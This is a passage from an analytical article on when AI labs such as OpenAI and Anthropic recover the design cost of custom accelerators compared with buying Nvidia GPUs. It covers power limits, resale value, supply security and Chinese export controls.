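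or about $34,000 over five years. With a $1 billion design cost, Google would need 29,000 chips. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced about 14% fewer tokens than the B200, and the answer rises to 50,000.

These cases favour Google because both chips ran in 8 bits. Running the B200 in 4 bits could remove most or all of the saving. A well-run programme can pay back quickly, but a single missing number format can decide whether it pays back at all.

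The payback is slower using the per-gigawatt figures. If a $35 billion gigawatt of custom chips did the same work as a $40 billion gigawatt of GPUs, the lab would save $5 billion per gigawatt and recover $1 billion after 200 megawatts. If the custom chips did 12.5% less work, the lab would save nothing.

Anthropic faces a harder test than OpenAI because it already buys Google's TPUs. Tan expects it to install 5 gigawatts of them in 2027. Anthropic's own chip has to beat both GPUs and TPUs, and a TPU reportedly cost it about $25,000. At the illustrative price of $24,000, its chip would have to do 96% as much work as a TPU to justify its purchase price. If it did 10% more work than a TPU, Anthropic would need 286,000 chips to recover $1 billion.

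### How large is a large lab?

Every 128 Jalapeños draw about 160 kilowatts, so one gigawatt can power some 800,000 chips, or fewer if it also has to run the cooling. The 125,000 chips in the example would need only 156 megawatts. Tan says OpenAI is on track to install 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027, which is about a million chips, or eight times the break-even number. At that volume, the design cost would be less than $1,000 per chip.

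A smaller company with a 20-megawatt site would have room for 16,000 chips. Saving $8,000 on each would total $128 million, enough to pay for a prototype but not a finished programme. Such a company should buy GPUs or rent someone else's custom chips.

The lab also has to reach that volume within one chip generation, because a better GPU will soon be available. A company that needs four years to install 125,000 chips would probably save nothing on the last half.

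### When power is the limit

If Jalapeño and Rubin produce the same number of tokens per dollar, qG equals P, the formula gives no break-even point, and OpenAI would never recover its design costs. This assumes, however, that the lab can always buy and power more GPUs. OpenAI is short of power rather than money, so the comparison should start from a fixed number of megawatts.

Suppose the custom chip produces 20% more tokens per megawatt than the GPU, at the same cost per token. If a gigawatt of GPUs costs $40 billion over its life, a gigawatt of custom chips costs $48 billion. Tan said that a lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt, so 20% more tokens would bring in another $6 billion a year, or $30 billion over five years. Subtracting the extra $8 billion for hardware leaves a gain of $22 billion per gigawatt. The lab would then recover a $1 billion design cost after deploying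 45 megawatts, or about 36,000 chips.

Tan's figure is generous, since he sells chips to these labs and helps finance them. If revenue is $10 billion a year per gigawatt, the gain falls to $2 billion and the lab needs 500 megawatts, or 400,000 chips. The calculation also assumes the lab can sell the extra tokens at the same price, which would no longer be true if the computing shortage ended.

A shortage of power also makes delay more expensive. At Tan's rate, a lab that leaves 100 megawatts unused for four months while it waits for its own chip loses $1 billion in revenue, as much as the design costs. Labs should therefore fill their sites with GPUs and install their own chips only as they arrive.

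### What the formula leaves out

Several other things can change the answer by more than the design cost does. The table applies each one separately to the example of 125,000 chips:

| Change | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| The GPU's price rises 10% | 89,000 |
| The lab waits three years for savings and could earn 15% a year elsewhere | 190,000 |
| The project has a 50% chance of cancellation after the money is spent | 250,000 |
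| A change in models cuts q from 0.8 to 0.5 halfway through the chip's life | 500,000 |
| Used GPUs sell for $8,000 and used custom chips for nothing | 625,000 |
| Nvidia gives a 5% discount on $20 billion of other GPUs | 0 |

Nvidia's GPUs are easier to resell than a lab's own chips. Every large cloud rents them, so an owner who no longer needs them can usually find another user, while almost nobody else could run a used Jalapeño. Thuener said Broadcom may guarantee part of the chips' later value when it arranges finance for OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that investors care about resale. She called such guarantees modest and low in risk. An analyst on the call said Broadcom's filing put its maximum exposure on the first $35 billion at about $29 billion. That maximum isn't modest, though the likely loss is far smaller.

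The lab can't do much about the risk that models change. It can keep the chip general, as OpenAI did. It can also delay a model change that wouldn't suit the chip, though it then has to wait for any improvement the change would have brought.

Engineers' time can be worth more than their salaries. If a lab's best kernel programmers could instead make a $20 billion fleet of GPUs 5% faster, that would be worth $1 billion, as much as the whole design cost. Huang claimed that his engineers' work at the labs produced gains much larger than 5%. A lab with few good programmers and a badly tuned GPU fleet should probably tune the fleet first. AI-written kernels make this choice easier because they free up programmers for both jobs.

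### Bargaining power and supply

The discount in the last row would pay for a chip even if the lab never built it. But it is hard to tell whether anyone has won such a discount because of custom chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia sets a price and keeps to it even when demand soars, fills orders roughly as they come in, and never sells to the highest bidder.

If that is right, having its own chip does little to lower the prices a lab pays Nvidia, but the lab may gain in other ways. Nvidia has reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI, which has its own chip, and $10 billion in Anthropic, which mostly uses Google's and Amazon's. Huang said he regretted that Nvidia couldn't invest in Anthropic earlier. Nvidia gets shares in return, so these investments aren't discounts, but they show that it is willing to pay to keep customers who have alternatives.

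A lab has little leverage in threatening to buy fewer GPUs while other customers would gladly take them. Huang acknowledged in the interview that GPUs were in short supply, and Nvidia's revenue has since doubled year on year. The bargaining value of a custom chip is probably small today, and will grow if supply catches up with demand. A lab that starts designing only then will have no chip to bargain with for about three years.

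For now, security of supply is worth more. Nvidia doesn't sell to the highest bidder, so a lab can't get more GPUs quickly by offering more money. Designing its own chip gives it a second source of supply. Tan said Broadcom had secured the supplies for $115 billion of AI chip sales in its 2027 fiscal year, and that customers wanted more. If a lab can't get a GPU instead, the right comparison is between the cost of the custom chip and the value of the work it does, which is usually much higher than the price of a GPU.

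### When the best GPUs are not for sale

Chinese companies have been in that position since October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. The rules have changed several times since then. In its November 2026 forecast for the next quarter, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from selling data-centre computing chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

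If a company can't buy the GPU, G drops out of the formula. Suppose a GPU's output would earn $100,000 over its life, after running costs. A domestic chip with a third of the GPU's performance would earn about $33,000. If each chip costs $24,000, the company makes about $9,300 on it and recovers $1 billion after about 107,000 chips. An American lab that can buy GPUs at $40,000 would never recover that money with the same chip.

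Huawei is the main supplier of alternatives. It sells its Ascend accelerators to other companies, so it can spread the design cost over many customers. It makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 Ascend chips, could do about 1.7 times the arithmetic of a GB200 rack but drew nearly four times the power. That trade makes sense for a company with plenty of electricity and no access to Blackwell, but it would be a very bad one for OpenAI.

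Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance have to choose between buying from Huawei and designing their own chips. For them, G is the price of Huawei's Ascend, which is much easier to beat than Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei also competes with Baidu and Alibaba in cloud computing, so they have good reason not to depend on it. Baidu said in 2025 that it was running a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and Alibaba designs accelerators through its T-Head unit. Reuters reported in 2024 that ByteDance was working with Broadcom on a chip that TSMC would make.

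Chinese designers have difficulty getting their chips made. American rules also restrict what TSMC can make for Chinese customers and, since December 2024, the sale of HBM to China. Huawei relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which lacks the most advanced lithography machines, and other Chinese designers may have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity. A company that can get only 50,000 chips made would lose money on a design that breaks even at 107,000.

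Export controls solve one problem that hurt Tesla and Microsoft, whose teams could always fall back on Nvidia or on models developed for its GPUs. Chinese engineers have a much stronger reason to make the domestic chip work. Dylan Patel says DeepSeek shaped its V4 model partly around Huawei's chip, which suggests that some of them are already doing so. But Chinese companies can still rent GPUs in other countries, and the more they rent, the weaker the case for designing a chip at home.
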